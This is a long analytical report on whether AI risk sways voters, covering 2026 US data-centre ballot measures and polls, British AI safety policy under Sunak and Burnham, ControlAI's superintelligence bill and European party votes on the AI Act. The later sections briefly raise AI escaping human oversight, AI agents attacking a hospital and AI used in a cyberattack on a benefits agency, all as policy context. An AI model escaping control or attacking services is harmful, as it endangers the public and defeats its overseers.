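The published results differ partly because they were counted at different times. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported early on the morning after the vote that 33 of 45 measures had been approved. Six more were heading for approval, five places had not yet posted any results, and data center opponents had lost only one vote. Among the later counts, Talking Points Memo (2026) reported that opponents won 40 of 41 votes, Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reported 43 of 44, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reported 44 of 47, with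 two still undecided.

Trackers also disagree about what to count. Talking Points Memo includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four zoning changes for data centers, which could count as one measure or four. Opponents there won by voting no, as they did in the village of Monroeville, where 87 percent voted against a proposal that favored data centers, according to Her Campus' *Ohio Voters Oppose Data Centers in the Midterm Elections*. A count of measures that passed would leave out these victories. This may be why Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives opponents two defeats out of 41 rather than one. Every count includes the defeat in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects.

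The 11 outright bans in Ohio passed with an average of about 73 percent of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In Piqua, voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta, including the mayor.

These places are not representative of the country, because many measures reached the ballot only after residents organized and collected signatures. In Upper Sandusky, campaigners for a ban needed 212 valid signatures and got 229. A town where few people objected to data centers would probably not have held a vote. A statewide group, Conserve Ohio, also helped communities draft their measures, which may explain why Ohio had so many.

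The votes show that people will restrict data centers when they can vote on the question directly, but they are much weaker evidence of how people view AI risk. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, said she was not against artificial intelligence.

### The exit polls

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's national exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Advocates of regulation often cite the combined 56 percent. In the same poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

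News organizations describe the item differently. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centers, Reason says "AI data centers", and Engadget and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* say "AI and data centers". None of these versions mentions catastrophe, but a voter who feared losing a job to AI and lived far from any data center could agree with the last one and not the others.

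Other polls suggest that far fewer people voted on the issue. In NBC's October poll, 3 percent called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1 percent said AI and data centers mattered most in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

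The exit poll probably overstates how much the issue mattered, because NBC asked about it by name and let voters call several issues major. If each voter calls half the listed issues major, the average issue scores 50 percent, even if some of those issues changed nobody's vote. The Cato Institute reports that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. People also explain a vote after they have decided on it. Someone who chose a Democrat out of anger at Trump could sincerely name data centers as another reason when asked about them.

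State results also suggest that these answers don't measure how much the issue influenced voters. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, yet the share of respondents there who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor was 55 percent, close to the 53 percent in Mississippi and 56 percent nationally.

Asking voters for a single top issue, by contrast, understates their concern about AI. Reason argues that some of the anger about data centers shows up under the cost of living. Three percent is also a lot for an issue that hardly anyone would have mentioned in 2024. The issue's real weight was probably between these extremes, and closer to the low one.

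In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major issue were more likely to vote Democratic. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll. The poll was sponsored by Climate Power, an advocacy group that wanted data centers to be a winning issue for Democrats. Even if the result is accurate, it may reflect the same anger about prices as the party's lead on affordability, which was about the same size, at 20 points, in Stagwell's national poll that month.

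### Did data centers win votes for Democrats?

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in The Conversation and republished in Talking Points Memo, 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities. Among those opponents, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 percent for the Republican.

Much of that lead would exist even if data centers had changed no votes. Opposition was 76 percent among Democrats, 67 percent among independents and 52 percent among Republicans. If the three groups were equal in size, which would produce the overall figure of 65 percent, 39 percent of opponents would be Democrats and 27 percent Republicans. This alone would give Democrats a lead of roughly 12 points among opponents, about half of the 23 points in the survey.

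After the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, opponents of data centers were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. Those traits therefore don't fully explain the link, but the link doesn't prove that data centers caused the votes. Trump said before the election that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, and a voter who already disliked him might have turned against data centers because he praised them. Anger about prices or distrust of large companies could also lead the same person to oppose data centers and vote Democratic. The researchers surveyed people at only one point in time, so they cannot separate these possibilities. They claim only that the industry's unpopularity "may have contributed" to the Republican defeat.

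A race in New Jersey gives the theory some support. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican congressman, won his district by 17 points in 2024 and lost it by three in 2026 to Zack Mullock, a Democratic mayor. Between the two elections, hundreds of residents protested at local meetings against an AI data center under construction in Vineland. Van Drew had supported the project but later backed away from it. One of its developers had called his support "critical", and its investors had donated to his campaign. Democrats also won the races for sheriff and county commissioner in the county that includes Vineland, The New Republic reports.

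The 20-point swing could reflect a backlash against the data center, but Republicans also lost South Carolina's Senate race after Trump had carried that state by 18 points, so the swing may have had other causes. Comparing towns near the Vineland site with similar towns farther away would give better evidence of the data center's effect than the district's overall result.

Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have chosen this message unless it worked, because campaigns test messages before they spend heavily on them. Their choice is some evidence that it worked, but message tests often measure whether voters agree with an ad, and people can agree with an ad without changing their vote. Campaigns also copy each other. Just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and Reason reports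 that some candidates had begun to talk about other things.

Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. This doesn't prove that the ads failed, because campaigns advertise most in close races, where the winner's margin is small, and much of the data center money went to competitive states. Reason suggests another explanation, which is that by the autumn so many Republicans had turned against data centers that Democrats could not distinguish themselves by doing the same.

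The other main explanation for the result is that voters were angry about prices, the Iran war and Trump himself. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centers. In the September New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on most issues but trailed slightly on AI, which would be odd if AI was drawing voters to them. Their victory was also too large for one minor issue to explain. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and needed 218 for a majority, so data centers would have had to decide at least 42 of those seats to change who controlled the House.

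The data center issue may well have decided a few close contests, and Van Drew's is a likely example. Democrats would very probably have won the House without it. The issue seems to have hurt politicians who were personally tied to a project more than it helped a party as a whole.

### What the result says about AI risk

Brad Carson of Public First told Miller and colleagues that voters' response to AI safety would force politicians in both parties to criticize technology in 2028. Greg Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Both men treat opposition to data centers as part of a wider fear of AI, and some evidence supports them. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centers in their communities. In Ohio, 58 percent of voters agreed that AI would hurt society.

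But hurting society can mean many things. When the researchers in The Conversation asked people to explain their views of data centers in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a large scale, which could be a concern about AI risk. Others may have just disliked the companies, so at most 13 percent raised AI risk, and probably fewer did.

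People who work on campaigns describe the wider fear in similar terms. Joseph Lopez, a Republican strategist in Texas, told Jacobson in *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years* that data centers had become the "concrete local embodiment of the broader AI anxiety". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the anxiety was about lost jobs, lost livelihoods, energy prices and corruption. He did not mention superintelligence among voters' concerns, although his group campaigns on it.

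Rutinel's victory is the best general-election result for AI risk, because he had worked on frontier AI rules and did not hide it. It shows that a candidate with this record can win a competitive seat. But many Democrats without such a record also won competitive seats, and Rutinel had also worked on state AI laws more generally. Alex Bores ran more directly on AI risk and lost his primary to a strong opponent who also wanted to restrain the industry. Neither race shows how many votes the candidate gained or lost because of the issue.

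After the November election, Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said that the "beat China" message had not resonated "at all in places that it really needed to". Republicans who agree with her may stop defending the AI industry in 2028, even without proof that defending it cost them seats. They can promise lower electricity bills instead, as Donalds did, without taking a position on frontier models.

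## The UK Conservatives' AI safety agenda and the 2024 election

American candidates in 2026 campaigned against data centers and said little about AI risk. By contrast, Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned in 2023 that humanity could lose control of AI, set up a government institute to test frontier models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The Conservatives then campaigned on other subjects in the July 2024 general election and lost. The institute continued after Sunak left office, and in November 2026 its warnings helped persuade a Labour prime minister to put AI risk at the top of his international agenda.

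### Sunak's program in 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" people could lose control of it completely. He quoted the statement in which hundreds of experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The government also published its own analysis of the dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited parts of the speech.

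Sunak had already put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, which he said was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He now announced an AI Safety Institute, which would examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. At the time, only the company that made a model tested it. Sunak didn't want companies "marking their own homework", and argued that only a government could properly judge a threat to national security.

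The summit took place a week later at Bletchley Park. On its first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). Sunak had insisted on inviting China, and both China and the United States agreed to the text. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the declaration as recognizing a need for joint action on frontier AI safety, but it was a statement of principles, not a treaty. Sunak also proposed a panel of experts modeled on the one that assesses climate science, and his proposal led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

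AI companies agreed at the summit to let the institute test new models before release. By May 2024 there were signs that some had not done so. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

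### Why Sunak did not legislate

In his speech, Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate AI: Britain should encourage innovation rather than stifle it, and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He repeated the second point when journalists asked him about it, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, contrasted his activity abroad with his light-touch regulation at home.

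Limited knowledge of AI is a better argument against some laws than others. Officials need to know which abilities are dangerous to set a limit on what a model may do. They need to know much less to require a company to hand over its model for testing, since the test is meant to identify those abilities. Sunak could have made the institute's access to models compulsory without answering the scientific questions he raised.

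Sunak promised not to rush to regulate AI partly because he wanted to look friendly to business, but businesses did not all want the same thing. The CBI (2023), Britain's largest employers' group, welcomed the promise but in the same statement asked for "immediate effective governance" to go with his international ambitions. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms wanted clarity and oversight. A modest law on testing frontier models might have lost him little support among companies that use AI, and it would have applied to very few companies that make it.

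Sunak credited the warnings to scientists, AI developers and the intelligence agencies, and did not mention pressure from Conservative members, voters or donors. He had also hired outside experts, and the Commons committee praised the talent his government had gathered in Whitehall. Unlike the organized groups that get American parties to adopt issues, most of the people behind Sunak's agenda had no leverage over his party. They could persuade him but had no way to make Conservative candidates raise frontier models with voters.

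### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised more than Sunak had done. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the manifesto's pledge to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge named a remedy and the companies it would apply to, which was more than most politicians offered at the time, but it was vaguer about the danger. Its stated aim, the "safe development and use" of AI, could mean preventing anything from biased software to human extinction.

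The pledge divided the two main parties, because Sunak relied on voluntary testing and Labour wanted legal requirements. The Commons committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, took a position in between. It supported Sunak's policy of leaving AI to the existing regulators for each sector, but said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if those regulators lacked the powers they needed. It also called the £10 million announced to help them "clearly insufficient".

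### Why AI risk was missing from the Conservative campaign

Sunak had given voters a reason not to care about AI risk. In his Royal Society speech, he said that losing control of AI was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. This was a fair summary of the uncertainty in 2023, and a prime minister who wants to avoid panic has to say something like it. But a party can't easily ask people to vote on a danger that its leader has told them not to worry about. The Conservatives also had no event like the Hugging Face hack to point to, since that happened two years after the election.

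Labour's later behavior also suggests that politicians thought the subject would win few votes. The LabourList article, written more than a year after the election, blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill. Liz Kendall, who had been Labour's technology secretary, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and added, "This has not been the case so far." Both remarks are about politicians' priorities, so they are only indirect evidence of what voters wanted in 2024, but they are consistent with the low salience of AI in American polls.

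Agreement between the parties explains less about why neither campaigned on AI risk. Both accepted that frontier AI could be dangerous, and Labour kept Sunak's AI Safety Institute when it took office. Neither would have gained by raising the subject if they had also agreed on what to do. But they disagreed about binding rules, and the Conservatives had the weaker position. If Sunak had campaigned on the risk of extinction, Labour could have asked why he had left AI companies free to refuse safety tests.

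The agenda may also have depended too much on Sunak. He launched it about eight months before the election, which is far too little time for a party to build issue ownership. He also put most of it into a government institute that Labour inherited. Labour wants to keep the institute too, so its supporters don't need to vote Conservative to preserve it. A few Conservatives have stayed active on the issue since, but as individuals.

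The Conservatives' wish to look friendly to business explains why they passed no AI law better than it explains why they did not campaign on AI safety. The institute placed no legal duty on any company, so Sunak could have advertised it without alarming investors. Low salience among voters seems the most likely reason he did not. The lack of a law also made his record harder to promote, because the institute could test models only if companies agreed.

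### Labour's missing bill

A King's Speech lists the laws the government plans to pass. In Labour's first, in July 2024, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. People expected a draft bill by the end of that year, but none appeared. The government then announced a consultation for late 2025, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

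Meanwhile ministers talked mostly about growth. Early in 2025 the government published an AI plan, largely the work of Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist. Towler reports in *The Question the Machine Asks* that the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, saw the plan as a deliberate turn from safety to growth. The government also renamed Sunak's institute the AI Security Institute that year. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (January 2026), Kendall said that Britain was "in a race for the future" and did not hold back companies with unnecessary red tape. She described the institute as one of the country's advantages in that race.

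Labour never publicly abandoned the pledge, but it did not bring forward a bill, and a bill from anyone outside the government had little chance of passing. The case shows that a manifesto promise does little to constrain a party if few voters notice when the party breaks it. Labour had a majority and faced fewer obstacles than American Democrats will in 2027, yet it passed no legislation on frontier AI in its first two years.

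There were arguments for waiting. The technology department said existing regulators already covered AI and could keep up with it. The most advanced models also come mainly from American companies, and the White House opposed strict regulation. A British law could govern what those companies sold in Britain but could not easily control how they trained models in the United States.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

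ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has pushed most persistently for a law. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that by December 2025 more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had joined ControlAI's call for stricter rules. They included Des Browne, a former defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, separately called for binding global rules that would require off switches and set "tripwires" for very powerful models.

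ControlAI next drafted a bill to outlaw the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP), introduced it on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Sanders introduced his own ban in the US Senate.

Sobel's British bill defines superintelligence by its threat to national security, whereas Sanders and Casar compare a system with human performance. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers a system that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert, displace or get around the human authorities responsible for the country. A program that only did office work better than people would be legal. But an official would find this definition harder to apply before the damage was done. Nobody can say how many operations make a system able to subvert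 a government, and a cautious developer and a reckless one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The bill therefore also covers "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. The government would monitor these and restrict them where necessary, which would let ministers act early. The effects would depend heavily on which inputs ministers listed, because some have other uses. Advanced chips, for example, are an obvious input to superintelligence but are also used in weather forecasting.

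On 11 September more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, along with 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted him to seek an international ban while Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

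Sobel had introduced the bill under a procedure that lets an MP who is not a minister make a short speech for a new law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely pass and often serve to pressure the government. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but the bill had little chance of passing without the government's support.

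ControlAI has found supporters in every large party group at Westminster and shown that former ministers are willing to talk about superintelligence in public. This support is less useful for predicting what a party will do at an election. Members of the House of Lords, such as Browne and Goldsmith, do not stand for election. MPs do, but they risk almost nothing by signing a letter, and the signatories are still a small minority of Parliament. By recruiting from all sides, ControlAI has made a law more likely but has also made any one party less likely to become known for the cause.

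### Burnham changes the government's tone

Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in 2026, was not initially a campaigner on AI, and later admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that Britain could make binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

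Labour ministers spoke about AI far more in September, when the warnings from American companies were in the news. Louise Haigh, the de facto deputy prime minister, told a trade union conference that AI posed "huge risks" to national security without proper safeguards. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reports that she also discussed jobs and children, and that a delegate asked her about unions' role in protecting workers. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, warned against both complacency and exaggeration the same day. At the United Nations, Burnham promised to work toward global standards but did not want to be a "doom-monger", according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*.

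In October Narayan announced changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes them as covering "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as a hospital attacked by an AI agent, and not to the company that built the agent.

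Narayan also revealed that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing them. Sunak had boasted in 2023 that the companies trusted Britain with privileged access, but three years later the US government was able to interrupt it.

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the business and science committee, asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI without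 people involved. Burnham called it the start of "a new conversation" and read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent him.

The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). It also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had appointed an AI minister.

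The warning followed a cyberattack the week before on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed suggested the use of AI tools. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible. The attack may be an example of AI misuse, but it does not show that AI systems are escaping human control, which Burnham also discussed in the session.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact":

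- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government's latest budget included £500 million to test frontier models, fund cyber defenses and protect schools, hospitals and councils. The AI Security Institute already has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

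No leader of a large party in either country has committed more of his government's attention to AI risk than Burnham, who has made AI the main goal of Britain's one-year G20 presidency. But his plan resembles Sunak's, with a summit, a set of principles and a well-funded institute. It still lacks the binding rules Labour promised in 2024. The compact also needs the United States to agree. If Trump refuses, Burnham can say he tried, and no company will have had to change anything. A domestic law on testing would be better evidence of commitment.

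### The opposition in late 2026

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, has gone further than Burnham. At his party's conference in September, he called for a global treaty to "press pause" on superintelligent AI and for an international safety agency modeled on the nuclear watchdog. The Jewish Chronicle's *The East End stood firm on Cable Street* reports that he compared AI with other existential threats and attacked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman by name. He also feared that Burnham's approach would leave Britain more dependent on Trump.

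Davey supports the pause, unlike the government, and some members of his party signed ControlAI's letter. But the pause was a small part of what he offered voters. The main announcements in LBC's *Ed Davey vows Lib Dems will ‘fight’ against cynicism and division* are a cut in income tax, a return to the EU's single market and customs union, and a promise to stop Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. AI comes near the end of the report. The Liberal Democrats were already known for supporting Europe, and nothing in the speech suggests that Davey wants to replace that reputation with one for AI safety.

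Kemi Badenoch now leads the Conservatives. In July 2026 Towler, a former head of press for Reform UK, looked for a Conservative philosophy of AI and found "only a posture toward regulation". As a rival, he has an interest in saying so, but the Conservatives would have been harder to dismiss if they had claimed Sunak's record and pointed out that they created the institute now advising Burnham. Badenoch can still make that point before the next general election, due by 2029. She would have a stronger case than Sunak did if she also supported requiring developers to give the institute access to their models.

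## How parties in the rest of Europe treat AI risk

By late 2026, no large party in continental Europe seemed to have become known for AI risk. A small party in Sweden existed to campaign on it, and members of several large parties wanted treaties or inspections, but when parties argued about AI, they mostly argued about competitiveness, civil rights and jobs. Campaigning on AI risk should still be easier on the continent than in Britain or the United States. Most countries there use proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, and the European Union has the strictest broad AI law yet, the AI Act.

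### What 3 percent of the vote is worth

Suppose that 3 percent of voters, spread evenly across a country, care enough about AI risk to vote for a new party. In Britain the party would win no seats, because it would not come first in any constituency. The Netherlands divides 150 seats in proportion to the national vote and has no separate threshold, so the party would win four or five. Sweden normally requires 4 percent and Germany 5 percent, so it would win no seats in either. But Germany had no threshold in the 2024 European election, where 3 percent was worth about three of its 96 seats.

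Small parties have used these openings before. The Dutch Party for the Animals entered parliament in 2006 with 1.8 percent of the vote and has held seats since. Volt, which campaigns in many countries for a more united Europe, won three German seats in the European Parliament in 2024 with 2.6 percent of the vote. The next year, it won less than 1 percent and no seats in Germany's national election.

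Once a new party has seats, it gets staff, speaking time and a place in televised debates, so large parties have to choose whether to ignore, oppose or copy it. If a coalition needs its votes, it can ask for a law in return. But proportional representation also gives large parties less reason to take up the issue themselves. A center-left party that loses 2 percent of the vote to an AI risk party may be able to govern with it afterward and leave the issue to its partner.

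### A Swedish party founded on AI risk

RegleraAI.nu, whose name means "regulate AI now", was one of the parties in Sweden's general election on 13 September 2026. It calls itself a single-issue party and warns on its website that the election could be Sweden's last. Its leaders are Axel Wennström, an AI safety engineer in San Francisco; Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics; and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer who won the International Mathematical Olympiad.

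The party wants Sweden to press the United States and China for an international agreement that bans superintelligence and pauses the development of more capable models. People could keep using the AI they already have. The party also wants a Swedish AI safety institute. Its website mentions unemployment and the power of AI companies, but puts loss of control first and biological weapons and cyberattacks second. The party has clearly adopted AI risk as an issue, and it is small and has never governed, as Hobolt and de Vries's theory suggests.

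Getting into Sweden's election was easy. 8 Sidor's *Många partier att rösta på* (2026) reports that a record 165 parties registered for the national parliament, including the Evil Chicken Party, and that most people had never heard of many of them. Entry was much harder in Denmark, where the Synthetic Party needed 20,182 signatures to stand and had four, according to TRT World's *Can an AI-led Danish party usher in an age of algorithmic politics?* The Synthetic Party used AI to write its policies and was not founded on fear of the technology.

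RegleraAI.nu had far more trouble getting noticed. Swedes vote with paper ballots that carry a party's name, and the party asks on its website for volunteers to help hand out its ballots. It very probably finished far below the 4 percent threshold for entering the Riksdag, which would have been about 260,000 votes at the previous election's turnout. The Social Democrats came first with 28.02 percent, the Moderates second with 19.85 and the Sweden Democrats third with 17.48, according to Valmyndigheten's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026).

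Its timing was also unlucky. The party could cite the Hugging Face attack, but the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with his warning only five days before the election, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace the day before it. Many Swedes had already voted by then.

Sweden's Pirate Party shows how much timing can matter. It campaigned for file sharing and online privacy. In the 2009 European election it won 7.1 percent of the Swedish vote, weeks after a court convicted the people behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. In the 2010 national election it got less than 1 percent. The trial had drawn a lot of attention to a specialist subject, and in a European election people could vote on it without giving up their say over who governed Sweden. This example suggests that an AI risk party's best chance is the 2029 European election, particularly if a serious incident happens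 shortly before it.

### Governments against the rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act began in 2021 as a European Commission proposal that mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building general-purpose models and did not want strict rules.

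The negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", and their developers also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Independent experts later drafted a code of practice to explain these duties, and it lists loss of control among the dangers developers should assess. The Act also covers many subjects other than AI risk.

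The three governments that resisted had little in common politically. Emmanuel Macron's party is liberal and Giorgia Meloni's is on the hard right. Social Democrats, Greens and liberals governed Germany together, and its economy minister, Robert Habeck, was a Green. The parties in those governments belonged to groups in the European Parliament that mostly voted for the Act. The dispute was therefore more between governments protecting an industry and a parliament trying to finish a law than between left and right.

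### How the party groups voted

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups of like-minded national parties. HowTheyVote.eu has two pages titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One records how MEPs voted on the Parliament's first version of the Act in June 2023, and the other covers the final version. The Parliament approved the final version by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024, according to *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* (Kroet, 2024).

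The table also shows the June 2026 vote on the Digital Omnibus, a law that delayed parts of the Act. The source for that vote is HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each figure is the percentage in favor among members who voted or abstained. The groups on the right reorganized after the 2024 election, so some don't have a figure for every vote.

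| Group | AI Act, June 2023 | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 39 | 14 | 20 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance, which includes Volt and the Pirates | 98 | 91 | 76 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 98 | 99 | 88 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 91 | 90 | 84 |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 61 | 64 | 17 |
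| Identity and Democracy (radical right) | 35 | 77 | – |
| Patriots for Europe (radical right) | – | – | 26 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (radical right) | – | – | 0 |
| Whole Parliament | 80 | 85 | 65 |

Four groups, from the Greens to the center-right, each cast at least 90 percent of their votes for the final Act, so none could later tell voters that it had regulated AI over its rivals' opposition.

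Between the votes on the Act, support fell from 39 to 14 percent in The Left and rose from 35 to 77 percent in Identity and Democracy, the largest changes of any group. Policing probably explains much of this. The first version completely banned AI for biometric surveillance, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, but the final version only limited its use by the police. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with the Greens, also attacked the final Act over facial recognition.

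MEPs voted on the whole text each time, so these figures don't show what a group thought of the rules for general-purpose models. A member who feared a catastrophe could have cast the same vote as one who only wanted to limit police cameras.

### The Omnibus splits the right and the French

The Omnibus began with more support than the AI Act had received. In March 2026 the Parliament adopted its opening position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. After negotiating a final text with the national governments, MEPs approved it in June by only 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Member governments adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026).

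Three groups on the right (the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations) accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Patriots had first tried to stop the vote with a procedural motion. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. It had mostly opposed the Act as well, so its members could have voted against AI rules in 2024 and against delaying them in 2026 because they wanted stricter ones.

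National loyalties mattered too. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained and seven voted in favor. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* found that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, although most members of their political groups supported the text. None of the Swedish members who took part abstained.

The Omnibus had little to do with AI risk. It postponed duties for "high-risk" systems, which in the Act means those used for purposes such as hiring, lending or policing. High-risk systems that are not part of another product now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The delay did not cover the duties for developers of frontier models, which had applied since August 2025. The Omnibus also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, which gave members who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the package.

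Supporters on the center-right talked about growth. EVP-Pressedienst's *Kircher/Mandl* (2026), a statement by two Austrian conservatives, praises the law for making it easier for European companies to use AI. One of them, Lukas Mandl, complained that the United States had just barred people outside the country from using one of Anthropic's most powerful systems. He did not ask why a system would need such restrictions, and concluded that Europe should build more AI of its own.

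Germany's 2025 coalition agreement has similar priorities. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised a program of 100,000 AI chips and said they would try to bring at least one large EU-backed AI computing center to Germany. They also wanted to apply the AI Act with as little bureaucracy as possible. These promises survived coalition bargaining, so investment in AI was probably a real priority for both parties.

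### What MEPs said after the September warnings

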